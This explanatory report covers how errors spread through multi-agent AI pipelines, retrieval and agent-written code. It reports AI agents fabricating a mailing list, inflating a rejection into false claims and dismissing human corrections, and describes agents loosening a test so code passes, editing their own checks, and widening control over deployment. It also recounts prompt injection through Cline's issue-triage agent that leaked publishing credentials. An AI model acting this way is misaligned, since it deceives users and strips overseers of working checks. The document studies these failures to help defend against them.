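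The later agents corrected few of these errors. Barrak gives repair rates between 1.3 and 10 percent, but these seem to be shares of all the exam questions, including ones the earlier agent had already answered correctly, so the totals are more informative. In the pipelines with structured handoffs, wrong answers fell from about 900 at the planner stage to about 690 at the end, a net reduction of just under a quarter. Most of that reduction came from pipelines that started with GPT-4o, the weakest planner. When Gemini, the strongest, went first, the later agents made almost no net difference.

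Some of the planner's importance comes from Barrak's method, which blames the planner for any wrong first answer that nobody fixes. All three agents may also have got a hard question wrong independently. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by checking what each agent could do alone. The planner in Barrak's study also proposed an answer instead of giving instructions, so the study only partly tests the effect of mistaken instructions.

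Flaws in earlier work can also cause agents that build on it to fail. In *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark for software maintenance, coding agents fix several bugs in one codebase, each on top of the earlier patches. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 (48 percent) occurred when the agents built on earlier agent-written patches but not when correct patches replaced them. Where the researchers could trace such a failure to a single file, the earlier patches had more often changed too little than too much.

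### Whether later agents catch mistakes

Large collections of failed runs suggest that a later agent in a pipeline can't be relied on to check an earlier one, although people who build pipelines often assume it will. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Roughly a third were failures between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had told it. Inadequate checking of results formed a separate category. In an example of this from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without verifying that the earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence.

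Srinivasan and colleagues studied why agents check less when they work in teams. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's.

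Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, and some decided it was another agent's responsibility. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender. Each coder's behavior was reasonable in one respect, because developers train agents to stay within their assigned task.

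Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other's work, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider safety. None of these reliably brought the teams back to the single agent's level. The teams did best when one coder was in charge of the whole program's safety and the team had a written safety specification.

Later agents catch some mistakes, more easily when the mistakes cause a visible failure. *ParaRecover* (2026), which tests agents on errors in their use of software tools, found that a wrong parameter was comparatively easy to locate, while a plausible but redundant call was the hardest to identify because it caused no failure. Checking during the work may also be better than reviewing at the end. In *ExComm* (2026), agents that compared their reasoning as they worked corrected 39 percent of their factual and logical errors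 with Gemini models and 62 percent with Qwen models, more than agents working independently or in sequence.

Warnings have a limited effect. Gong and colleagues found that a general warning improved answers only slightly, while pointing to the exact error helped more. In *SecondChance* (2026), which restarts agents after something has gone wrong, even telling them where the error was made little difference. A repair plan helped substantially, but the best of twelve models still completed only 54 percent of recoveries with one, and six completed fewer than 10 percent. The results may differ because Gong's agents only had to write a new answer, while the agents in *SecondChance* had to undo an error and then finish the job.

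Better models make fewer mistakes to pass on, but they do not reliably resist the mistakes they receive. On four of Gong's question sets, the older GPT-4o mini gave up 12 percent of the answers it could get right alone, and four newer models gave up between 10 and 17 percent. In the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and only one to five points for the less capable Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In the news recommender task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's record on one task is a poor guide to its behavior on another.

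Extra reasoning time does not guarantee that an agent will avoid forbidden actions either. In Sun's experiments, GPT-5.4 chose a forbidden action in 18 percent of runs with extended reasoning and in none without it, though each setting had only 68 runs.

### From declared handoffs to undeclared ones

Nearly all of these experiments used declared handoffs, in which the researchers decided which agent would read which output and made sure it did. An agent searching a folder may overlook a file or open an outdated version, so these rates apply only once an agent has read the output.

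A test of labels by Gong and colleagues gives the best reason to expect similar behavior in undeclared channels. When they presented the draft as unverified output from a tool, or removed its source, the agents gave up correct answers about as often as before. The result is solid for one of their two question sets, but the other was too small to be conclusive. An unsigned file could thus have as much influence as a message from a known colleague. Some of the Claude Fable 5.1 agents in Eichhorn's experiment did dismiss a stranger's note as possibly untrustworthy, but that note was a request addressed to other agents, whereas a sales figure without an author looks like ordinary data.

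Undeclared channels also lack some of the protection that the experiments provided. Hsu's agents had all the official evidence and were instructed to use the previous judgment "for reference only" and form their own. The forecasting agent had no such instruction and no second source. GPT-4o mini got 14 percent of Gong's reading-comprehension questions right with neither the passage nor a draft, and 86 percent with only the draft. An agent that has only a draft has almost nothing to check it for errors against.

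Constraints are probably lost more easily too. An agent that knows who will read its handoff can include the conditions that reader needs. The sales agent was writing for a manager who already knew the rules on large orders, so it had no reason to mention them. Responsibility is likely to be weaker as well, because Srinivasan's agents had a common manager and product, whereas agents that interact only through a folder have no shared result to test. None of these experiments measured that situation directly.

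Many organizations run several copies of one agent, which may make errors easier to pass on. In Hsu's chains, when an agent received a stance that differed from its own view based on the evidence alone, it adopted that stance in 76 percent of cases if the sender ran on the same model and 53 percent if the sender ran on a different one. Chains of identical models also retained more of the comments' influence overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

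## Documents that later readers treat as evidence

An agent that doubts a figure can look for a second source, but this helps only if that source got the figure independently. Suppose somebody at the furniture company copies the sales agent's total onto a slide, and a planning agent copies it from the slide into a quarterly report. The forecasting agent can now find 1,200 chairs in three documents. All three repeat the same miscount, and the agent can't tell this from anything in the folder.

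Writing a claim down also separates it from its original context. In conversation, a listener can ask how the speaker knows something, but a file often carries only a title and a date, and readers tend to assume that its author had a reason for writing it. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* (2026), an essay about people who ask one model for a second opinion on another's output, calls the result an "illusion of independent validation". The models rely on similar data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The essay argues from principle, without measurements, but a public experiment with agents has produced a clear example.

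### The list of 93 contacts

In the AI Village, run by a research initiative called AI Digest, agents from several companies each have their own computer, share a group chat and pursue a common goal while members of the public watch and comment. In 2025 four agents set out to write a story, which they called "Resonance", and to celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes what happened when they needed people to invite:

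1. OpenAI's o3 told the others about a mailing list of 93 people. It had invented the list, as it had earlier invented a budget and a phone.
2. o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".
3. All four agents tried to recover the contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that the file did not exist and never had, but they went on searching for four days.
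4. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, which produced the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts. o3 eventually added some media outlets.
5. The agents gave up and accepted that the list had never existed.

At first the list rested only on o3's word. Sonnet's file added no contacts, but its name contained the right number and the word "export", which implies that somebody had copied the list from somewhere else. The file probably became proof at the start of step 3, when the agents treated its emptiness as a loss of data. An empty file fits "the contacts are missing" and "there were never any contacts" equally well, but only the first gives an agent something to recover. The people correcting them were right about the list, yet a file with that name did exist, which may have made the correction easier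 to dismiss. (The agents might also have searched on o3's word alone. Nobody ran the episode again without the file.)

The rebuilding in step 4 could have done more lasting harm than the search, because it replaced an empty file with lists of real addresses. An agent that later found one of those lists would have had much less reason to be suspicious.

### When the record outweighs the correction

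AI Digest observes that the other agents tended to take o3's inventions at face value and write them into their own memories. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to a memory file, and that it summarizes the file when it grows too long. Within a session, an agent can still check its action log if something looks wrong, but after several summaries, often only the conclusion is left.

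Kozobarich describes agents searching for a document they had imagined. This seems to be a separate search, since it lasted a day. When people told the agents that the document did not exist, they took this as gaslighting. The agents had logs to support them, but these showed only that they had searched for the document and discussed it. An agent later wrote a history of the Village in which the group "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A newcomer who read that history would see the search presented as a matter of principle.

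In another case, a claim became more exaggerated each time the agents repeated it. They had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to nonprofits. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that their tool was useful and made a note to mention it in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organizations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90 percent.

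These are anecdotes from a long-running public experiment, and they don't show how often such things happen. A great many other records had no effect. Kozobarich reports that the agents wrote onboarding guides, lessons and histories that hardly anyone reopened. Most false records in a shared folder probably have no effect either, because a record does harm only if somebody later relies on it.

### References to papers that do not exist

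Some references in published research list a convincing title, authors and journal for a paper that doesn't exist. Language models have produced such references since they first became popular. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. More recent work has counted how many fabricated references reach print.

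In 2026, Topaz and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, and Zhao and colleagues published the two largest counts, which Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined three computational linguistics conferences, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives yearly rates for the same conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) covers surveys of language-model research.

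| Literature | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 (Topaz and colleagues) | 97.1 million references from about 2.5 million papers | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers |
| Four research archives, estimate for 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | 111 million references over several years | About 147,000 fabricated references; 0.21 to 1.91 percent, depending on the archive |
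| Computational linguistics, 2024 and 2025 | 17,842 papers | 295 papers affected; 0.28 percent in 2024, 2.59 percent in 2025 |
| Computing education, up to 2026 | 464 suspicious references, checked by hand | 30 fabricated references in 14 papers |
| Recent surveys of language models | 50 surveys | About 0.14 percent of references |

The rise in fabricated references is fairly consistent. Topaz and colleagues found at least one in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, 1 of every 458 in 2025, and 1 of every 277 in early 2026. At the main computing education conference, the count rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

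The level is much less certain. Topaz's totals come to one fabricated reference in about 24,000, while Zhao's estimate for the same biomedical archive is 0.27 percent, or one in about 370. The periods differ, but the definitions probably matter more. Topaz checked only references that carried a standard identifying number, and counted one as fabricated if the number led to a different paper and the title appeared in no major database. Zhao counted all unmatched titles above the rate before language models, which includes fabrications without a number but may also include real works missing from the databases. Processing errors can also inflate such counts. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* first reported that 17 percent of references were fabricated, but almost all of that came from errors in extracting and classifying the references, and the corrected figure is 0.14 percent.

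Neither of the large studies shows that a language model wrote any particular reference, since people can fabricate them too. Some of the faulty references also cite real papers. In one from the computing education study, the title and conference were real but every author was wrong. The counts measure how many fabrications are published, not how many readers rely on them.

### Which pages a search brings back

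A false page can influence an agent only if a search finds it. Researchers reported in 2024 that some retrievers, programs that rank passages by relevance to a question, placed machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Work from 2026 suggests that this effect occurs in some retrievers and comes from how they were trained.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contained both human-written and machine-written passages. The top five results were scored from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written). The five retrievers trained on large sets of questions paired with passages marked as relevant leaned toward machine-written text on all 14 collections, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results.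 After one of those eight, Contriever, received the same kind of training, its score on one collection fell from 0.280 to 0.012. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) found that Contriever favored human-written text on two other collections before such training and machine-written text afterwards.

It is less clear why training has this effect. Huang and colleagues point out that passages marked as relevant and machine-written text both tend to have more predictable wording than other text, so a retriever could learn to use predictability as a shortcut for judging relevance. But in their data, predictability correlated only very weakly with ranking. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own encoders and found that it matched relevance hardly better than chance.

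A preference between two versions of the same content helps machine-written copies displace the pages they came from, even though it doesn't introduce an error by itself. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) showed this in a controlled test in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then had a small model write 20 articles per question. Each article combined some of the ten pages, and the model was instructed to write like a specialist in search optimization. The researchers added the articles one at a time. Once the articles made up two-thirds of the pages, they took about 80 percent of the top ten results, both with a ranker based on a language model and with BM25, a standard method that matches words.

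The accuracy of the answers stayed close to 68 percent with BM25 and rose slightly, to 70 percent, with the language model. So a company that monitored only accuracy would have seen nothing unusual while most of its evidence turned into rewrites of the same ten pages. The number of sources per question had tripled, but the added sources contained little or no new evidence. The articles did contain the right answer more often than the original pages, so ranking them highly was partly justified.

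### Chatbots that cite machine-written pages

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the 26,266 different pages the chatbots cited. Of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract, a detection program classified 16 percent as machine-written. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. These are probably underestimates, because the detector missed almost a third of the articles from a group of sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. The researchers also read 200 of the flagged pages and found no statement that the author had used AI, so a reader has little chance of telling without a provenance label.

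*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports a much higher share of machine-written pages among those ChatGPT cited, at 38.9 percent in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. Druck and Smith work at a marketing firm, and most of their questions ask for the best product, business or place of some kind. Marketers have the most reason to publish machine-written pages that answer such questions. On more general questions, the share was 20.6 percent in January and 27.5 percent in June. Druck and Smith also used a different detector and counted pages of mixed authorship, so their results don't contradict the lower figure. Neither study's results give the rate for the web as a whole.

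Grokipedia is a useful case because its articles are known to be machine-written, so no detector is needed. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia on 27 October 2025, and it had 885,279 articles a day later. Fortune (2025) noted that many of them cite Wikipedia at the end. A chatbot that cites both encyclopedias for the same fact may therefore be giving two references to one source. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that 6.0 percent of Grokipedia's citations lead to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blocked, twice the share on English Wikipedia.

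Chatbots began citing Grokipedia within a few months of its launch. The search-marketing company Ahrefs found it cited in more than 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9 percent, according to a report from The Verge excerpted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Ahrefs also found it in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Copilot answers and two Perplexity answers. Another marketing firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia made up 0.01 to 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's daily citations, as Storyboard18 reported. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Ahrefs counted responses, each of which can contain many citations, while Profound counted citations, and the firms presumably used different prompts.

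Use may be heavier on some subjects than the average suggests. In a Guardian test described in Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answering just over a dozen questions, on subjects such as Iran's political structures and the British historian Richard Evans. The sample is far too small to give a rate, but it suggests that chatbots are more likely to cite Grokipedia when a question is obscure.

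### Whether the steps join into a loop

For the loop to close, a system's claim has to get into a document, and the system then has to find that document and treat it as support. The case that comes closest on the public record dates from 2024 and started with people. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* tells most of the story:

1. In early 2024 a team under Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, published two blog posts and two preprints (papers without peer review) about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up.
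2. By April, Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fit.
3. Some scientists cited the preprints as real research. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, identifies one such paper, by three researchers in India, in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*.
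4. The journal retracted that paper after the hoax came to light, and the preprint server removed both preprints.

The preprints contained plenty of warnings, including acknowledgments thanking colleagues at the Starship Enterprise and, in at least one, a statement that the entire paper was made up. Readers who saw only the citation or the chatbot's answer saw none of these warnings.

There are two documented paths from the preprints, one to the chatbots and one to a journal. These paths would form a loop if a chatbot had led the scientists to the preprints or had later used the *Cureus* paper as a source, but neither is established.

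Druck and Smith simulated what happens when a model's answers become its sources. They had a model answer a question ten times, using pages that real chatbots had cited. The model then expanded one of its answers into an online article, the researchers replaced one of the original pages with that article, and the model answered again. In a second version they replaced every page at once, and in a third they added the articles to a growing pool and used a search to choose among them. Of 1,528 runs, 79.6 percent ended in what they call collapse, which means that all ten answers named exactly the same items if the question asked for a list, or that all the answers they compared were paraphrases of each other if it didn't.

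One question was about the best current streamers on the video site Twitch. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only a few. After five rounds, every name appeared in either all ten answers or none. One streamer had gone from half the answers to all of them, while another who had appeared often was gone. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time. So a model could come to give the same answer every time even though no evidence favored it over the alternatives.

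When a single model-written article was among the original pages, the answers to 23 percent of list questions collapsed, compared with 29 percent when such articles replaced all the pages. Without any of these articles, the answers did not collapse. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the pages would predict, even after the researchers allowed for quality.

The simulation differs from the real web in ways that probably make collapse more likely. One model wrote and read all the new pages, and no person published anything new in the meantime. Some questions had already collapsed before the first article was added, including 32 percent of the non-list questions in one search version. Collapse is a loss of variety, so it does not show whether the answers became less accurate. The simulation shows that the loop can sustain itself once it closes, but these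 experiments do not show how often a chatbot retrieves its own earlier answers on the live web.

### What interrupts the loop

Rankers can keep out pages whose flaws they can detect. Yu and colleagues ran a second test in which the 20 added articles contained plausible but false names and numbers. The ranker based on a language model kept almost all of them out of the top ten. With BM25, they took 19 percent of the top-ten places, but the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them, and its accuracy fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The language-model ranker had, however, let in the fluent, mostly accurate rewrites from the first test, so filtering out false pages does not prevent ten pages and their rewrites from being counted as thirty separate sources.

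Developers can also reduce a retriever's preference for machine-written text. Huang and colleagues did this in two ways. They chose training examples so that a passage's style no longer predicted its relevance, and they removed the part of the retriever's internal representation that distinguished machine-written from human-written text.

A chatbot that favored established websites would exclude many machine-written pages. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, the 25 most cited sites received 24 percent of all citations but had only 2.9 percent of the machine-written pages. The other machine-written pages were spread across more than 1,700 sites, most of which had only one or two. But a chatbot restricted to large sites would also lose many good small ones. Large sites can also contain unreliable material. PubMed Central, the second most cited site after Wikipedia, is the archive in which Topaz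 and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references.

People catch some of what gets through. Wikipedia's editors keep lists of sources they distrust, and *Cureus* retracted its bixonimania paper. Badalova and Mayr report that the organizers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them. Reviewers had already approved those papers, and the problem was caught only when somebody looked specifically at the references.

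Looking up every paper's references by hand would take a lot of work, and software doesn't yet remove much of it. Badalova and Mayr tried five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. An editor using it would still have had to look up 68 of the 104 by hand.

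## Agent-written code in deployment pipelines

Fabricated references reach print partly because nobody has the job of looking them up. Software teams have automated much of the equivalent checking for code. A submitted change usually goes through a deployment pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, build and release the software, and every release gets a version number. These steps stop many errors, but they also deliver whatever passes to programs and people the agent has never encountered.

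### One change from commit to release

Suppose the furniture company moves the code that adds up orders into a small program that several teams share, and asks a coding agent to stop it counting duplicates. The agent makes the program skip any entry whose order number it has already counted, which removes the duplicates. But the company delivers some large orders in two parts, which appear as two entries with the same number, so the program now leaves out the second part.

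The agent saves its edit as a commit (a recorded set of changes) and opens a pull request, a request to merge it into the main copy of the code. At this point, the only checks are those the agent chose to run. Opening the pull request can start automated workflows, some of which contain other agents, so the first reader of the agent's description of its fix may be another model. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched 196,938 active repositories (projects with their full history) on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 6,345 in which a workflow had at some point called a coding agent. Of the agent workflows still present, about 38 percent seemed to be for reviewing changes and 34 percent for sorting incoming reports.

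The change then goes to review. The reviewer sees the description and the edited lines, which don't mention split deliveries, and has to assume that the change fits the rest of the company's business. Many agent changes skip review anyway. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025. In its two datasets, 79 and 49 percent of the agents' pull requests had no recorded comment or review from another person. This may be because project owners use agents on their own code and see no need to ask anyone. But that wouldn't explain why, among outside contributors without write access, 83 percent of human pull requests got a review and only 64 percent of agent ones did. These figures probably overstate how many changes nobody looked at, since someone may have read a change without leaving a comment.

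Then the pipeline runs its tests, one of which recomputes last year's total and fails if the result differs from the published figure by more than 1 percent. The new code's total is 3 percent low. The agent raises the limit to 5 percent and correctly explains that the old figure contained duplicates. The test now passes, which shows that the code meets the test's criteria, and everyone downstream assumes that those criteria cover what they need.

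In the build step, the pipeline downloads the outside packages the code depends on and assembles the program. It checks that each package exists and is compatible with the others, but not that each name leads to the package the author intended.

Finally, the pipeline publishes the result as version 2.4 in the company's package store. The store checks the publisher's credentials but not whether the totals are right. Finance's commission calculator and the tax program both use the newest compatible version, so they pick up 2.4 at their next build and start undercounting large orders. The agent had no list of these programs, and their owners never saw the pull request.

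### Files that change later runs

The raised test limit stays at 5 percent for every later change, whoever writes it. Edits to pipeline configuration files also affect later changes, because these files determine which tests run and what has to happen before a release. Edits to the instruction files that coding agents read when they start a task can have the same effect. If an agent adds "ignore differences in yearly totals below 5 percent" to such a file, later agents may follow it without knowing about the case that prompted it.

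Agents rarely edit pipeline configuration. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that configuration files accounted for 1.1 percent of agents' file changes (7,817 of 711,923) in a dataset from October 2025. Automated runs succeeded about as often when a pull request changed the configuration (75.6 percent) as when it didn't (74.9 percent). This suggests that agents' configuration changes seldom break the pipeline. The success rates don't show whether those changes made the pipeline easier to pass, because a run with fewer or looser tests also counts as a success.

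Soualhi and Suleiman describe a problem they call circular verification, in which an agent changes both the product and the checks on it in the same pull request. In their study, about 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure files, most often pipeline configuration. These got slightly more review than similar pull requests that left the infrastructure alone in one dataset and less in the other, although the second result rests on 80 pairs and could be due to chance. Between 43 and 56 percent of the agents' combined changes merged without a recorded comment or review, typically in about half an hour. Only 19 percent of comparable human changes merged that way. The study counts all edits to infrastructure files, so it doesn't show how many weakened a check.

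Instructions and configuration are also becoming harder to tell apart. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer tool, turns a text file of instructions into a workflow that runs an agent, so rewording a paragraph in that file may change what the pipeline does. Ogenrwot and colleagues found the tool in 0.4 percent of newly added agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 and in 27 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

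### Small extensions of authority

Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, ask what happens if agents gradually gain more authority over pipelines. They distinguish two kinds of authority. An agent with data-plane authority can act within one run of the pipeline, for example by writing a patch or rerunning a failed test. An agent with control-plane authority can change the rules for all runs, such as the configuration, the deployment policy or the approvals a release requires.

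In the research prototypes and commercial products they examined, safety came mainly from controls around the agent: people approve merges, permissions limit what the agent can touch, and automated gates block bad changes. None relied on formal guarantees about the agent's behavior. In their argument, a team first lets an agent write patches, which it does well. The team then lets it repair workflow files, because broken workflows hold up its patches. Later the team may also let it adjust the error rate that triggers a rollback, because the old setting causes false alarms. Each extension is reasonable given the one before. But by the end, the agent can alter the gates that made the first extension safe, and people have lost much of their control over releases without deciding to give it up.

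Barnes and colleagues present this as a conceptual argument and report no project in which it happened. They found no system that let an agent change deployment policies, approval gates or workflow definitions without human approval.

A proper test would follow individual projects for several years and record both what their agents could do and who decided on releases. Nobody appears to have published such a study, and the existing data bear on the argument only indirectly. The half-hour merges reported by Soualhi and Suleiman suggest that human approval can be cursory even where it formally exists. Many teams also leave an agent's authority unstated. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85 percent of agent workflows started by opening an issue or posting a comment restrict who can trigger them, but only 19 percent declare what the agent's access token permits.

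Agents' authority can also shrink. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 44 percent of repositories that adopt agent workflows have none left within a year. Some of these may have moved the workflow to another repository, where the search could not find it. Even so, the figure fits poorly with a steady accumulation of authority. Their dataset contains every version of each workflow, including its declared permissions, so researchers could use it to check whether permissions widen in the projects that keep their agents.

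### What happens to agent code after merging

Four studies from the second half of 2026 compared merged agent code with human code from the same repositories. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines to see whether and why later commits changed them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one, and people or a language model confirmed each match. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reversals. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) also tracked lines, and tested how much the answer depends on the method.

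| Study | Code followed | Outcome | Agent code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | 182 repositories, May 2025 to May 2026 | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 6,075 merged pull requests, December 2024 to June 2025 | Pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Kraishan | 26,283 merged pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Pull requests reversed within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
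| Rahman and colleagues | 2,802 merged pull requests, followed to December 2025 | Lines changed for any reason, each pull request counted once | 28.0% | 34.5% |

Agent-written code doesn't seem to change more often overall than human-written code, but it may need repair more often. Xia and Miller found no clear difference in total changes, but agent-written lines received corrective changes at a 49 percent higher rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues estimated that the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written code. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true excess could be as small as 5 or 10 percent.

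Findings about agent-written code depend heavily on the method. When Rahman and colleagues re-ran five published designs on their own data, changing a single analytical choice changed each result. Xia and Miller's finding of more corrective changes, for instance, depended on how the researchers sorted commits into bug fixes and other work. Rahman and colleagues then analyzed code survival in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of the analyses than chance would explain. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed faster changes when every line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together.

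Kraishan's reversal rates need similar caution. Kraishan counted a pull request as reversed if a commit with a revert-style message touched its most-changed file within 90 days. In a busy file, that commit may have reversed something else. Still, the gap between Codex and Devin is wider than the gap between either one and human developers, so an average for "AI code" hides large differences between agents. Some of the gap may come from the tasks people give each agent. The size of the changes is another factor. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a code-analysis tool to check 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, and most of the differences between agents disappeared after adjusting for how much code they had changed.

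Findings conflict on whether agent code is less secure than human code. Kraishan found suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, in 2.9 percent of agent pull requests and 4.6 percent of human ones. Xia and Miller, who used a different tool and more recent code, found that security warnings per line were 14 percent more common in agent code, and serious warnings 51 percent more common. Most of the code in these studies dates from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

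Two of Xia and Miller's findings concern build-up over time. When the share of agent-written code in a project was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8 percent higher, and the increase was similar for commits by human developers. Agent code also changed faster, relative to human code, in projects that merged more work without review. But review and the five other project characteristics they examined together explained only about 6 percent of the variation between projects.

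The agent that wrote the code is often the next to work on it. In Takerngsaksiri's data, 70 percent of the confirmed fixes to agents' pull requests came from the agent that wrote the original code. This saves human work, but a fix by the same model may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. None of the four studies tested whether this happens.

### The same invented package in many projects

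The same flaw can appear in unrelated projects, even if no files pass between them, because their models tend to make the same mistakes. Invented package names are a well-measured example. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the packages they named against the live registries in November. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist when the model named them. All five models, from four companies, had 104 invented names in common. A developer who asks a second model to check the first may therefore get the same wrong name from both.

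An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented, so that anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's code. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others.

These rates probably overstate what reaches merged code, because the models answered without searching a package registry, which agents can do, and a build normally fails if a package doesn't exist. Agents also add few packages. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that 1.3 percent of 26,760 pull requests added a new one. The build step is less likely to stop a real package with a known vulnerability, because it installs normally. According to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026),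 agents that added or updated a package chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46 percent of the time, more often than people did.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how an unauthorized release reached its users:

1. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which an agent sorted incoming issue reports. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands.
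2. On 1 January, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported a weakness in this arrangement. Cline did not act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February.
3. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials. It deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one stayed valid.
4. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an outsider used that token to publish version 2.3.0.
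5. At 11:23 a.m., Cline released a corrected version. It also revoked the token.

An outsider could steer Cline's issue-sorting agent through the text of an issue and, through a shared cache, reach the credentials for publishing releases. The agent could read the code but not change it. However, workflows in a GitHub repository can share a cache even if they don't explicitly use it, and Cline's nightly release workflow loaded files from that cache. The cache was an undeclared channel from the agent to the release process, much like the package cache that connected OpenAI's test agents.

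The agent did not write the release, so the case is not evidence about the quality of agent-written code. Version 2.3.0 was the previous version with one added instruction, which installed openclaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. The outsider bypassed Cline's tests and reviews by publishing directly to npm with a valid token. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that an outside monitoring company flagged the release about 14 minutes after publication.

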